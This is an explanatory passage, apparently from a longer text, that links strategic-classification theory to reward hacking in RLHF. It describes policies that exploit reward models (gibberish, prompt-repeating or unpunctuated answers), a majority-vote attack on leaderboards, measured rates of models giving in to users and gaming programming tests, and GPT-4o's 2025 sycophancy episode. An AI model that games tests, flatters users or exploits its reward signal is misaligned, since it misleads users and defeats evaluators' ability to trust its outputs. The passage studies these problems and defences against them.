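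Reports keep some value as long as the spread in manipulation ability is finite. Qian and Yu's employer hires people with excellent credentials without asking for a report, and lets some of the others qualify by submitting an exceptionally strong one. If no applicant can exaggerate by more than 50, a report of 130 still proves a true quality of at least 80. Very few people can produce such a report, so the second route fills few jobs, and its benefit roughly halves each time the spread doubles. It also works only if manipulation ability has an upper limit and the employer knows that limit.

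The Kenyan cost estimates come from fieldwork around 2019 and 2020, so they may already be out of date. A designer who cannot keep measuring costs has to choose a rule using rough estimates.

### Committing to a single rule

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study a designer who gets only one attempt. Unlike the designers in the online settings, she can't publish a rule, watch how people respond and correct it. This restriction is realistic for financial regulation or an exam that decides students' futures, where experiments may be impossible or unfair. Her rule applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of features, and she must guess how much it costs people to change their features in each direction.

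Their Theorem 3.1 concerns any two different cost functions of this kind, c₁ and c₂, and any number ε between 0 and ½. They prove that there is a population with the following properties:

- For each cost function, some rule makes no mistakes.
- Every rule that is perfect under c₁ has an error rate of ε under c₂.
- Every rule that is perfect under c₂ has an error rate of 1 − ε under c₁.

(The published statement has c₂ instead of c₁ at the very end. That must be a misprint, since a rule cannot be both perfect and wrong under the same cost, and the proof confirms that c₁ is meant.)

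In the exam, for example, suppose every deserving applicant has a true score of 60.2 and every undeserving applicant has 59.8. If applicants can add 2 points, a cut-off of 62 separates them perfectly, because deserving applicants can reach 62.2 and the others only 61.8. If they can add 3 points, the two groups can reach 63.2 and 62.8, so a cut-off of 63 is perfect. But if the designer sets the cut-off at 62 when applicants can add 3 points, all the undeserving applicants get in. If the designer sets it at 63 when they can add only 2, all the deserving applicants fail.

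If a tenth of the applicants are deserving, overestimating their reach gives an error rate of 10% and underestimating it gives 90%. If half are deserving, both mistakes give 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A smaller mistake would produce the same error rates in a population where the two groups are closer together. A more precise estimate therefore cannot give the designer a useful guarantee for every population unless it is exactly right.

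Such populations are contrived, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also consider a more ordinary one. In Theorem 3.2, half the applicants are deserving, and each group's features follow a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction. Let m be the distance from the centre of each group to the midpoint between them, and let ε now stand for the designer's error about how far strategic movement will carry applicants towards acceptance. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, her mistake adds

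Φ(m/σ) − ½ × [Φ((m − ε)/σ) + Φ((m + ε)/σ)]

to the error rate.

If m = 2 and σ = 1, the two centres are 4 apart. The groups then overlap slightly, so even a designer who knows the cost exactly gets 2.3% of decisions wrong.

| Error about movement, ε | Added error, in percentage points | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 5.7 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 22.7 | 25.0% |
| Very large | 47.7 | 50% |

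Small errors do little harm in this population, unlike the one in Theorem 3.1. But a small error about cost can produce a large error about movement, because movement depends on the inverse of the cost. Suppose there is one feature and the manipulation budget is 1. If a unit of movement costs 0.5 and the designer thinks it costs 0.4, she expects applicants to move 2.5 units when they actually move 2. That error of 0.5 adds 1.4 points. If a unit costs 0.05 and she thinks it costs 0.04, she expects them to move 25 units when they actually move 20. She has again underestimated the cost by a fifth, but the error about movement is now 5 and her decisions are almost no better than chance.

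The directions that are easiest to manipulate therefore need the most accurate estimates. The error caused by a wrong estimate can also grow with the number of features. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's numerical examples, where the designer misjudges every direction by the same percentage, the added error climbs towards 50 percentage points as features are added.

### Why a cautious guess can fail

A designer who doesn't know the cost of manipulation can make more mistakes by assuming it is very low than by ignoring manipulation. She might assume a low cost in the hope that a rule strict enough for the worst manipulators will be safe against everyone else. In the exam, suppose applicants can add 2 points but she prepares for 20 and sets the cut-off at 80. Only people with a true score of at least 78 can pass, so everyone between 60 and 78 fails despite deserving to pass. If all true scores are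 equally common, 18% of her decisions are wrong. If she had ignored manipulation and set the cut-off at 60, she would have wrongly admitted only the 2% between 58 and 60.

The raised cut-off works only because deserving applicants also move to meet it. If the designer overestimates how far people can move, she asks deserving applicants to move further than they can. In Theorem 3.2, overestimating and underestimating are equally harmful, since the formula depends only on the size of the error ε.

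Caution is a better strategy when a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a wrong rejection. The two mistakes count equally in these results, but a developer who fears one disastrous output might give more weight to wrong acceptances.

### Preparing for a set of possible costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose replacing the single guess with a set C of plausible cost functions and choosing the rule with the best worst-case result over that set. Suppose the exam's designer knows only that applicants can add between 2 and 20 points to their scores. The best cut-off by this standard is 71. If applicants can add 2 points, she wrongly rejects everyone between 60 and 69, and if they can add 20, she wrongly admits everyone between 51 and 60. Either way, she gets 9% of decisions wrong. A cut-off of 62 or 80 would produce no errors at one end of the range but 18% wrong decisions at the other.

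With many features, the calculation becomes a contest between two problems:

minimise over rules w the maximum over costs c in C of the loss of w under c.

The inner problem takes a rule as given and finds the plausible cost function that gives it the highest loss. A cost function has a separate cost for every direction, but for a linear rule, only the greatest change that manipulation can make to a score matters. That change is u × ‖w‖*, the budgeted length times the dual norm, so the algorithm searches over only this number. It sorts the training examples by the value at which each one starts or stops contributing to the loss, and checks the total loss at each of those values.

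The outer problem changes the weights to reduce that worst loss. Counting mistakes directly would make this hard, because a tiny change in the weights can suddenly put acceptance within an applicant's reach. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld use a smoother loss. For an applicant with score s and true label y (+1 or −1), it is

max(0, 1 − y × (s + u × ‖w‖*)).

The loss is zero when the applicant's score, after the largest possible rise, is on the correct side of the cut-off by at least 1. It grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way, and it is at least 1 for every wrong decision, so the average loss is never lower than the error rate. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add a penalty on the dual norm. If the penalty coefficient is at least the share of deserving applicants multiplied by the budgeted length u, the problem is convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

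The algorithm alternates between the two problems, finding the worst cost for the current rule and then adjusting the rule against it. After T steps on n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate under the worst cost in C is at most the lowest worst-case loss that any rule can achieve, plus a term of order

LB/√T + (X + u) × (B + √ln(1/δ))/√n.

Here X is the size of the largest feature vector in the training data, L measures how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and B is an upper limit on the dual norm of the rule under every cost in C. The first part comes from stopping the algorithm early, and it halves when the number of steps quadruples. The second comes from limited data and halves when the number of examples quadruples. A version that uses only a small batch of examples in each step is nearly as fast.

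The guarantee is relative, like Hardt and colleagues', so it is weak when no rule does well across the whole set of costs. It also covers only costs in the set. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld suspect that performance would decline gradually if the true cost lay just outside it, but they don't prove this.

### When some changes cost almost nothing

A cautious designer will be tempted to include very low costs in her set. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld treat B as a fixed constant, so they do not work out what happens as the lowest cost approaches zero, but the answer follows from their theorem.

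Suppose a rule has two features with weights w₁ and w₂, and that moving each one by a unit costs p₁ and p₂. With straight-line distance, the dual norm is

‖w‖* = √((w₁/p₁)² + (w₂/p₂)²).

With weights of 3 and 4 and both prices equal to 1, the dual norm is 5. If the second price, p₂, falls to 0.1, the dual norm rises to about 40, and at 0.01 it is about 400. An applicant with a budget of 2 could then raise the score by about 800 points instead of 10. As p₂ approaches zero, the dual norm grows without limit, and B has to grow with it. When p₂ is 0.01, B is 80 times as large as when p₂ is 1, so the designer would need roughly 6,400 times as many examples to keep that part of the bound the same.

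The only way to prevent this is to reduce w₂, the weight on the easily manipulated feature. To keep the dual norm at or below B, the designer must keep w₂ at or below B × p₂, so the largest permitted weight shrinks in proportion to the price p₂. As p₂ approaches zero, so does the permitted weight, and in the limit the rule ignores the feature. When w₂ is zero, the dual norm in the example is 3, however small p₂ becomes.

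The exam has only one feature, so ignoring it means giving everyone the same verdict. Suppose the designer knows that applicants can add at least 2 points but is unsure of the upper limit. The highest possible score is 100, so a cut-off above that would reject everyone. With a cut-off of exactly 100, she wrongly rejects the 38% whose true scores are between 60 and 98 if applicants can add only 2 points. If they can add 80, she wrongly admits the 40% whose true scores are between 20 and 60, and any lower cut-off would wrongly admit more. Once the upper limit passes 80 points, the safest choice is to reject everyone, which is wrong for the 40% who deserve to pass.

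Björkegren and colleagues applied the same reasoning in Kenya. They left out every feature whose manipulation cost they had not measured, which they describe as implicitly assuming that those features cost nothing to manipulate. This sacrificed some predictive power. In simulations reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, dropping the most manipulable features sometimes made predictions worse, because even manipulable features contain some information.

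### What a reward model would have to ignore

Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 are about a designer who misjudges the cost. A developer who sets the KL penalty avoids that mistake, but knowing the cost exactly does not help when changes have zero cost.

When a policy is trained without a KL penalty, changing its outputs has no cost. The reward model can still safely reward a feature if the policy cannot increase it without also increasing the true reward. The argument above seems to imply that the reward model should give all answers the same score, but that goes too far because the theorem assumes that manipulation leaves the true label unchanged, whereas training can make outputs better.

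The reward model should ignore features that the policy can increase freely while the true reward stays the same or falls. For example, longer answers might have tended to be better in people's comparisons because they contained more information. A reward model that learned to prefer length would predict those comparisons well, but the policy could then add words without adding information to raise its reward. Ignoring length would prevent this but make predictions less accurate for ordinary answers.

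Doing this for every such feature would be difficult. In Kenya the features had names, and the researchers could remove incoming texts from a rule by setting one weight to zero. A reward model reads raw text, and the developer may not know which traits affect its scores. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's algorithm and bound apply to linear rules, so she could not use them directly on the reward model. She could list the superficial traits she knows about and train the model not to respond to them, but it could still respond to traits she had not thought of.

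In the Kenyan study, Björkegren and colleagues excluded a feature until they had measured how hard it was to manipulate. Standard reward model training instead uses any trait that helps predict people's choices, without checking how easily a policy could produce it.

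## How does reinforcement learning search a reward model?

A trait that raises the score without improving the output does harm only if training finds it. Training searches by trial and error, so it can find such a trait without anyone knowing which traits the reward model responds to.

### One training step

Suppose a policy answers the same prompt four times, and the reward model scores the answers 1, 2, 3 and 10. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) recommends a simple method for RLHF called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average of the other three scores from that answer's score.

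| Score | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 2 | 4.67 | −2.67 |
| 3 | 4.33 | −1.33 |
| 10 | 2 | +8 |

Training then changes the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, by

η × average over the four answers of [advantage × ∇ log π(y)].

The last factor, ∇ log π(y), is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log probability of answer y fastest. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and η sets the size of the step.

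In a toy policy with a separate parameter for each possible answer, raising an answer's parameter by 1 multiplies its probability by e (about 2.72) relative to answers whose parameters stay the same. With η = 0.1, this training step multiplies the relative probability of the best answer by 1.22 and those of the other three by 0.97, 0.94 and 0.90. Ten such steps with the same four scores would make the best answer about seven times as likely relative to answers outside the sample.

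The answer that scored 3 becomes less likely even though it beat two of the others, because the 10 raises the average it is compared with. Without this comparison, the update would not depend only on relative scores. Each of the four positive scores would make its answer more likely, and the result would depend heavily on which answers the policy happened to produce. Subtracting the others' average reduces this noise, and it does not bias the result because the average leaves out the answer's own score.

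Many large runs use a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the whole group's average score from each output's score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Rufus-Air* describes a side effect of the division. If one output in a group of 16 beats 15 equal ones, its advantage is 3.75 whether it wins by 1 point or by 0.1. An applicant would not spend as much on a small gain as on one ten times larger, but GRPO can reinforce both equally strongly. *Rufus-Air* reports that dropping the division in a stage with noisy scores led to better results on held-out questions at every comparison.

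The advantage applies to the answer as a whole. An answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so an advantage of +8 pushes up the probability of every token in the answer, including those that contributed nothing to the score. Training has to average over many outputs to separate the traits that earn reward from those that accompany them.

### In what sense the feedback is a gradient

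Training tries to raise the expected reward, which for a prompt q is the sum of π(y) × r(q, y) over all possible outputs y. Nobody can compute this sum, because there are too many outputs. But its gradient, the direction of steepest increase in the policy's parameters, equals

average of r(q, y) × ∇ log π(y) over outputs y from π.

A sample of outputs can be used to estimate an average. The estimate from four answers is noisy but correct on average, so small steps in the direction it gives tend to raise the expected reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of this estimate, all of which use the reward only as a number.

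A reward model also has a gradient. It first converts each token into a list of numbers, and anyone with its weights can calculate how the score would change with each number. For a text of 100 tokens with 4,000 numbers per token, one such calculation gives 400,000 slopes, which suggest which words to change before anyone tries them. A query gives a single score, and standard RLHF uses only that score, even though the developer has the reward model's weights. For example, the RLOO implementation in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) treats rewards as constants when it computes the policy's gradient, so the policy gets no information about how the reward model produced the score.

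Even so, a score is much more useful for searching than a pass/fail verdict. If the evaluator only accepted or rejected answers, with a cut-off of 12, all four answers in the example would fail, every advantage would be zero, and the step would change nothing. *Rufus-Air* reports a similar problem with questions prepared for training a search agent. In eight attempts at each question, the policy never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%, so almost half would have given no gradient.

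Reward model scores rarely tie, so almost every group of outputs gives the policy some direction to move in, even if all the outputs are bad.

### How many queries a policy gets

The number of queries is the number of training steps multiplied by the outputs scored in each.

| Run | Outputs scored by a reward model | Data used to train the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, first round | 48,000 or 192,000 | Comparisons on 1,000 prompts |
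| *DeepSeek-R1*, final stage | At most 205,000 | 66,000 comparisons and 106,000 safety labels |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | About 819,000 | 82,000 comparisons |

Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in each round, with batches of 32. They collected 256 outputs at a time and went through each collection four times. They do not define a step. If it is one update on a batch, each collection lasts 32 steps and the reward model scores 48,000 outputs per round, but if every step uses 32 new outputs, it scores 192,000. Even the lower figure is 48 queries for every prompt in the reward model's training data.

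The largest count of reward model queries comes from *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes training reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The developers used a batch size of 128, eight outputs per prompt, about 800 steps and no KL penalty. That makes about 819,000 queries if the batch size counts prompts, or about 102,000 if it counts outputs.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that training with reward models for more steps could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Each step produced 512 outputs, and fixed rules scored the reasoning problems, so the reward models scored fewer than 205,000 outputs. Training ran much longer when rules could check all the answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went through 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million outputs.

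A person applying for a loan or a job usually gets only one try or a few. Even the fraudster who worked out a phone lender's algorithm had only 30 SIM cards.

A policy can query the reward model as many times as the developer chooses, with no daily cap and no risk of a ban. The queries still take computing time, mostly to generate the outputs. According to *RLHFSpec* (2025), generation accounts for more than 68% of RLHF's running time. Wolf and colleagues' four rounds took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, including training the reward models. Even on the lower count of outputs, this is less than 0.7 seconds per output, although their policy was small and its answers were short.

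The developer's computing budget limits how long the search lasts, but computing time is not a manipulation cost because it doesn't increase with an output's distance from the base policy. A bizarre output takes about as long to generate and score as an ordinary one of the same length.

### Why repeated queries cause trouble

Organisers of machine-learning competitions have a similar problem. Participants submit predicted labels for a test set, and a public leaderboard shows how many of the predictions match a hidden set of correct labels. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how to climb such a leaderboard without knowing anything about the task:

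1. Submit k random lists of yes-or-no labels and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the labels right.
3. For each item, take a majority vote of the lists you kept, and submit the result.

By chance, each random list matches slightly more or slightly less than half of the hidden labels. The lists that survive the second step all agree with the hidden labels a little more than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With n hidden labels, Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability 2/3, the final list's error rate on the leaderboard is below 50% by an amount of order

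√(k/n).

Suppose there are 4,000 hidden labels and a participant submits 1,000 random lists. By a standard normal approximation, the best single list will score about 52.6% on those labels, and the majority vote will score about 61%. The majority vote will still be only 50% accurate on any other data. In Blum and Hardt's experiment with 4,000 hidden labels, the attack produced a strongly inflated leaderboard score, but the final list did no better than guessing on 8,000 other labels.

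The participant uses the feedback only once, to construct the last submission. If the participant had fixed all the submissions in advance, the largest gap between apparent and true accuracy would be of order √(log k / n), which grows much more slowly than √k. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies √k by 10 but √(log k) by only about 1.7. The usual small margin of error for a score applies to entries chosen without looking at earlier scores.

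A reward model that stays fixed during training has fixed errors. Some outputs score above average because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. The policy-gradient step reinforces both. Over thousands of steps, training can combine many small overratings, much as a majority vote can combine many lucky guesses about a test set's fixed labels.

The formula √(k/n) does not apply to RLHF. It describes random guesses at n separate labels, whereas a reward model generalises from its training comparisons, and its scores carry information about quality. A reward model can also be badly wrong about an unfamiliar kind of output on the first query. The leaderboard result still shows that hiding everything except the scores doesn't protect an evaluator from someone who can keep submitting queries.

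Blum and Hardt propose a defence called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. They prove that, for k submissions and a holdout set of n examples, the leaderboard's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which barely grows with k, however cleverly the participant chooses submissions. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a participant can get around the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that needs only the improvements the Ladder reveals.

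The Ladder would also stop most of the learning in RLHF. If the policy's best previous score on the prompt were 12, the reward model would return 12 for all four answers in the example, and every advantage would be zero. The policy could no longer exploit small errors in the scores, but it also couldn't learn that one answer was much better than the other three.

Repeated queries do not always lead to overfitting. Blum and Hardt found little of it in a real competition where 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, about nine each. They suggest that people who check only whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Reinforcement learning makes far more queries and uses the differences between all the scores.

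### What the policy never samples

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the texts a policy samples and others that closely resemble them. The policy can in principle write any text, but Ahmadian and colleagues point out that earlier training has already concentrated the probability on a few tokens at each position. The search therefore starts in a small part of the possible texts.

If a trait appears in one of every 1,000 outputs, it will appear about 40 times in 40,000 outputs. If scores typically vary by 2 points and the trait adds 1 point, the advantages of those 40 outputs will sum to about 40, give or take 13 by chance, which is enough to clearly push the policy towards the trait. The 40 outputs can come from 40 different prompts, because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt.

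Suppose an exploit needs three independent traits at once, each found in one of every thousand outputs. The exploit will appear in one of every billion outputs, so the chance of seeing it even once in 40,000 draws is about 1 in 25,000. If the traits earn no reward separately, training will almost certainly never find the exploit, however high its score.

If the reward model gives some reward for each trait by itself, training makes all three more common. Once each appears in a tenth of outputs, the combination appears in one of every 1,000, or about 40 times in the next 40,000 draws. Training can then reinforce the combination directly, so the policy can learn an exploit that was too rare to find at the start.

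Useful abilities can develop in the same gradual way. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning grew steadily longer during training, although the rules rewarded only correct answers in the right format. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Over shorter runs, training may mostly make existing abilities more reliable. When *Rufus-Air* was trained on programming problems, the share it solved in a single attempt rose from 68.6% to 75.9%, but the share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose only from 85.1% to 87.4%.

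The sampling settings can make the search narrower still. *Nemotron-Cascade* used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Suppose one token at some point in an answer has a probability of 0.999 and another has 0.001. The temperature reduces the second token's chance to about 1 in 100,000, and the 95% limit then removes it, so the policy would never sample an exploit that depended on that token there. But these settings do little to stop a trait such as length, which a policy can build up from many ordinary tokens.

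Sampling therefore limits what a policy can find, but unlike a manipulation budget, this limit shifts during training. In the theory, a budget limits how far an applicant can move from their original features, which are fixed. A policy samples from its current distribution, so each change that training reinforces becomes the starting point for further search.

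## What happens when strange outputs cost nothing?

If a company's screening software gave high marks to cover letters with a paragraph of nonsense in the middle, few applicants who knew this would send one, because they would look ridiculous if a recruiter read it. Inventing a degree can lead to dismissal or prosecution, and even the harmless tricks in the earlier examples, such as buying books or getting friends to call, took money or effort. The manipulation cost c(x, x') adds all of this together, so theorists don't need to say how much of it is money and how much is fear of embarrassment.

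A policy in training faces none of these deterrents, because it has no savings, reputation or legal liability. The only penalty in the standard objective is the KL term, which some developers omit. Developers can add other penalties, such as one for long answers, but they have to think of each one in advance. An applicant's fear of looking ridiculous, by contrast, deters even tricks that no employer has thought of.

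The reward model could supply some of this deterrent. People dislike nonsense, so a network trained on their preferences might learn to give it low scores. But the people who compare answers mostly see competent ones and seldom get to reject an answer with gibberish in the middle, so the network may score such answers wrongly.

### Searching for bad answers with high scores

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find strange answers that a reward model overrates. Call the reward model under attack r₁. The ideal target is an answer that r₁ scores highly and people dislike, but asking people about every answer in a training run would be expensive. The researchers therefore used a second reward model, r₂, in place of the people. Their method, Adv-RM, trains the policy to maximise

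r₁(q, y) − λ × r₂(q, y),

as long as r₁(q, y) is above the average that r₁ gives to the base policy's answers to the same prompt. An answer below this threshold earns r₁ minus a large constant instead.

The researchers scaled both reward models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10, an answer that both models score at 1 earns 1 − 10 = −9, while an answer that r₁ scores at 1 and r₂ at −2 earns 1 + 20 = 21. An answer that r₁ scores at −1 and r₂ at −3 would earn 29 without the threshold, but it earns −26 with the threshold at 0 and a deduction of 25. The policy therefore does best with answers that r₁ scores high and r₂ scores very low. The formula has no KL term, so it doesn't penalize the policy for moving away from the base policy.

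Bukharin and colleagues compared this search with two methods that modify an existing answer. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms and keeps the versions that raise the score most. StyleAdv rewrites the answer in another style, such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose. Both leave the content of the answer largely intact, so their changes resemble those of an applicant with a small manipulation budget.

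Each attack produces a pair of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used two criteria for success:

- **Standard:** r₁ gives the attacking answer a higher score than the other answer, while the gold reward is lower.
- **Strict:** r₁ scores the attacking answer above the base policy's average, while its gold reward is more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average.

The strict criterion is there because two nearly identical answers can meet the standard one by chance. If gold rewards are normally distributed, the strict criterion requires an answer among the worst 2.5%. The researchers say 5%, which would count both ends of the distribution.

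In the synthetic experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The researchers used its labels to train r₁ and r₂, two 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random order of their training data. The table gives success rates on test prompts.

| Method | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Style rewriting (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |
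| Policy trained too long on the ordinary reward | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Policy trained to find bad answers (Adv-RM) | 100% | 100% |

Adv-RM needed only four attempts per prompt, while the editing methods had at least 50. The researchers kept whichever of Adv-RM's four answers r₁ and r₂ differed on most. Synonym swaps sometimes reversed a close comparison but never produced a terrible answer with an above-average score.

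Adv-RM could write anything, unlike the editing methods, but it also had a different objective, which rewarded answers that r₂ scored low. The policy in the third row could write anything too, and it did worse than synonym swaps by the standard criterion, so that freedom may not explain the difference by itself.

### Three public reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers. They had no gold reward for these models, so they used only the standard criterion and asked judges which answer in each pair was better. Four people judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced which answer, and they could call a pair equal.

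| Reward model | What it wrongly rewarded | Adv-RM | Synonym swaps | Policy trained too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that only repeat the prompt | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 18% | 18% |

With so few samples, most of these rates have a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the gap between Adv-RM and the other methods. The reward model's size gave little protection, since an attacking policy that started from a language model with 8 billion parameters exploited a reward model with 340 billion.

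A developer would have had trouble predicting these flaws. She also learns little about the next reward model by fixing one, because attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, and attacks involving the Skywork model transferred only weakly.

The researchers also used two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, as judges on 128 prompts. All the judges found that 99% or 100% of the attacks on the Skywork model succeeded. For the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, however, people found that 83% of the attacks succeeded, DeepSeek-R1 found 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since the researchers counted an AI judge's preference only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the attacks fool the AI judges. If so, an AI judge added to catch strange outputs may miss some of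 the same ones that the reward model misses.

### Seeking reward and seeking bad answers

Adv-RM's success rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF goes wrong. To test ordinary training, Bukharin and colleagues found the number of steps that gave the best policy, then trained for three times as long on the usual reward. In the synthetic setting, the resulting policy met the standard criterion on only about 8% of prompts. Its answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

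An ordinary policy gains nothing when an answer gets worse, but under Adv-RM's objective with λ = 10, the policy gains as much from lowering r₂ by one point as from raising r₁ by ten. On training prompts, the full method met the strict criterion 93% of the time, compared with 16% when r₁ and r₂ had equal weight. Without the threshold, the attack never succeeded, presumably because the policy could get more reward from answers that both reward models scored low.

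Strategic classification also studies people who want a favourable decision, and an applicant who buys books does not want to be a bad student. In that respect, the applicant more closely resembles the policy trained too long. But the safety margin that Shen and colleagues add to a cut-off works whatever an applicant's motives are, because nobody below the old cut-off can reach the new one. Adv-RM shows that these reward models have no such margin against a policy that can write anything, because reinforcement learning can find bad answers with high scores. Ordinary training may still miss most of these answers, so a developer can get good results without a guarantee.

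The 8% figure could be too low. Training for three times the best length still took only 150 steps, far fewer than in the large runs described earlier, and a longer search might raise the figure. The gold reward also came from the same 70-billion-parameter model that rewards gibberish in long texts, so it may have scored some bad answers too highly. By human judgment, the policy trained too long succeeded 18% to 24% of the time against the three public reward models. However, synonym swaps did about as well against two of the three, so many of these cases may be close calls on which people and reward models often differ.

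*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes a policy that was trained only to maximize reward but could produce only gibberish, because a fixed random permutation scrambled its tokens before the reward model scored them. At first, the scrambled answers had an average score of −18.15, and just over 1% of them scored higher than an answer to the same prompt by OpenAI's GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to choose tokens that would score well once scrambled. By the end, the gibberish averaged 43.78, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers, and it scored higher every time. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a 26-point difference means the reward model predicts that people would almost certainly prefer the gibberish.

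This experiment also suggests why ordinary training rarely ends in gibberish. Most gibberish scores badly, so training would usually discourage a fluent policy that happened to produce some. High-scoring gibberish is rare, and the policy in the experiment found it only because it had no sensible answers to give instead. An ordinary policy starts with fluent answers that already score fairly well, which seems to protect it from ending in gibberish even without a penalty for strange outputs. This doesn't protect it against flaws that it can reach through small changes to ordinary answers.

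### Training the reward model on its own mistakes

One way to penalize strange outputs is to subtract points when two reward models disagree about an answer. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement was a good sign of low quality among Adv-RM's answers, where its correlation with gold reward was −0.70. Among the base policy's answers the correlation was only −0.05, so penalizing disagreement there would mostly add noise.

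They preferred to correct the reward model itself, by the following procedure:

1. Run the attack and keep the answers that score above the threshold and cause unusually large disagreement between r₁ and r₂.
2. Pair each one with an above-average answer from the base policy, labelled as the better of the two. The attack succeeds so often that nobody has to check the labels.
3. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
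4. Attack the new reward model in the same way.

The attack no longer worked after two rounds, so the rounds ended there. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another.

With the corrected reward model, policies trained on real preference data kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. In the synthetic setting, the best gold reward rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality held up as training continued. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF, because it trained three reward models at 32 GPU-hours each and three policies (two attacking policies and the final one) at 192 each.

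*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which combined several kinds of adversarial training, further supports the approach. Policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the base policy per token than policies trained against the original reward model, and an AI judge preferred their answers.

But when an attack stops working, the developer learns only that one search, with one starting policy and one choice of r₂, found nothing more. Shen and colleagues' safety margin comes from a formula that covers every move within an applicant's reach, including moves that nobody has tried. Adv-RM can also miss mistakes that all the reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If r₁ and r₂ both overrate a bad answer at 2, the attack's reward with λ = 10 is 2 − 20 = −18, so training steers the policy away from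 the flaw. Shared mistakes are likely when the models learn from the same comparisons.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, later tested the defence on flaws of this sort. They measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, how often it gamed the tests on a programming task, and how long its summaries were. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

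| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | Adv-RM defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% |
| Games the programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% |
| Average length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 |

The defence removed about 60% of the increase in giving in to users and just under 40% of the increase in gaming tests. Beigi and colleagues attribute the rest to biases in the training data that both reward models had learned.

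They also trained a different attacker, the Hacker, to raise its reward without being detected by the Auditor. The Auditor is a second network that estimates from the reward model's internal activity whether an answer is genuine. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker from winning with degenerate text, so it has to look for exploits in plausible language. When they retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, policies gave in to users 43.1% of the time and gamed the tests 32.3% of the time. Both rates were lower than with Adv-RM's examples, so the second search evidently found flaws that the first one missed.

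Beigi and colleagues got the best results by using the Auditor during training to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. This lowered the rate of giving in to users to 36.4%, close to its level before reinforcement learning. Gaming fell to 18.4%, still almost five times its original rate.

### Flattery in a released model

The exploits that survive these defences need not look strange. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

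OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

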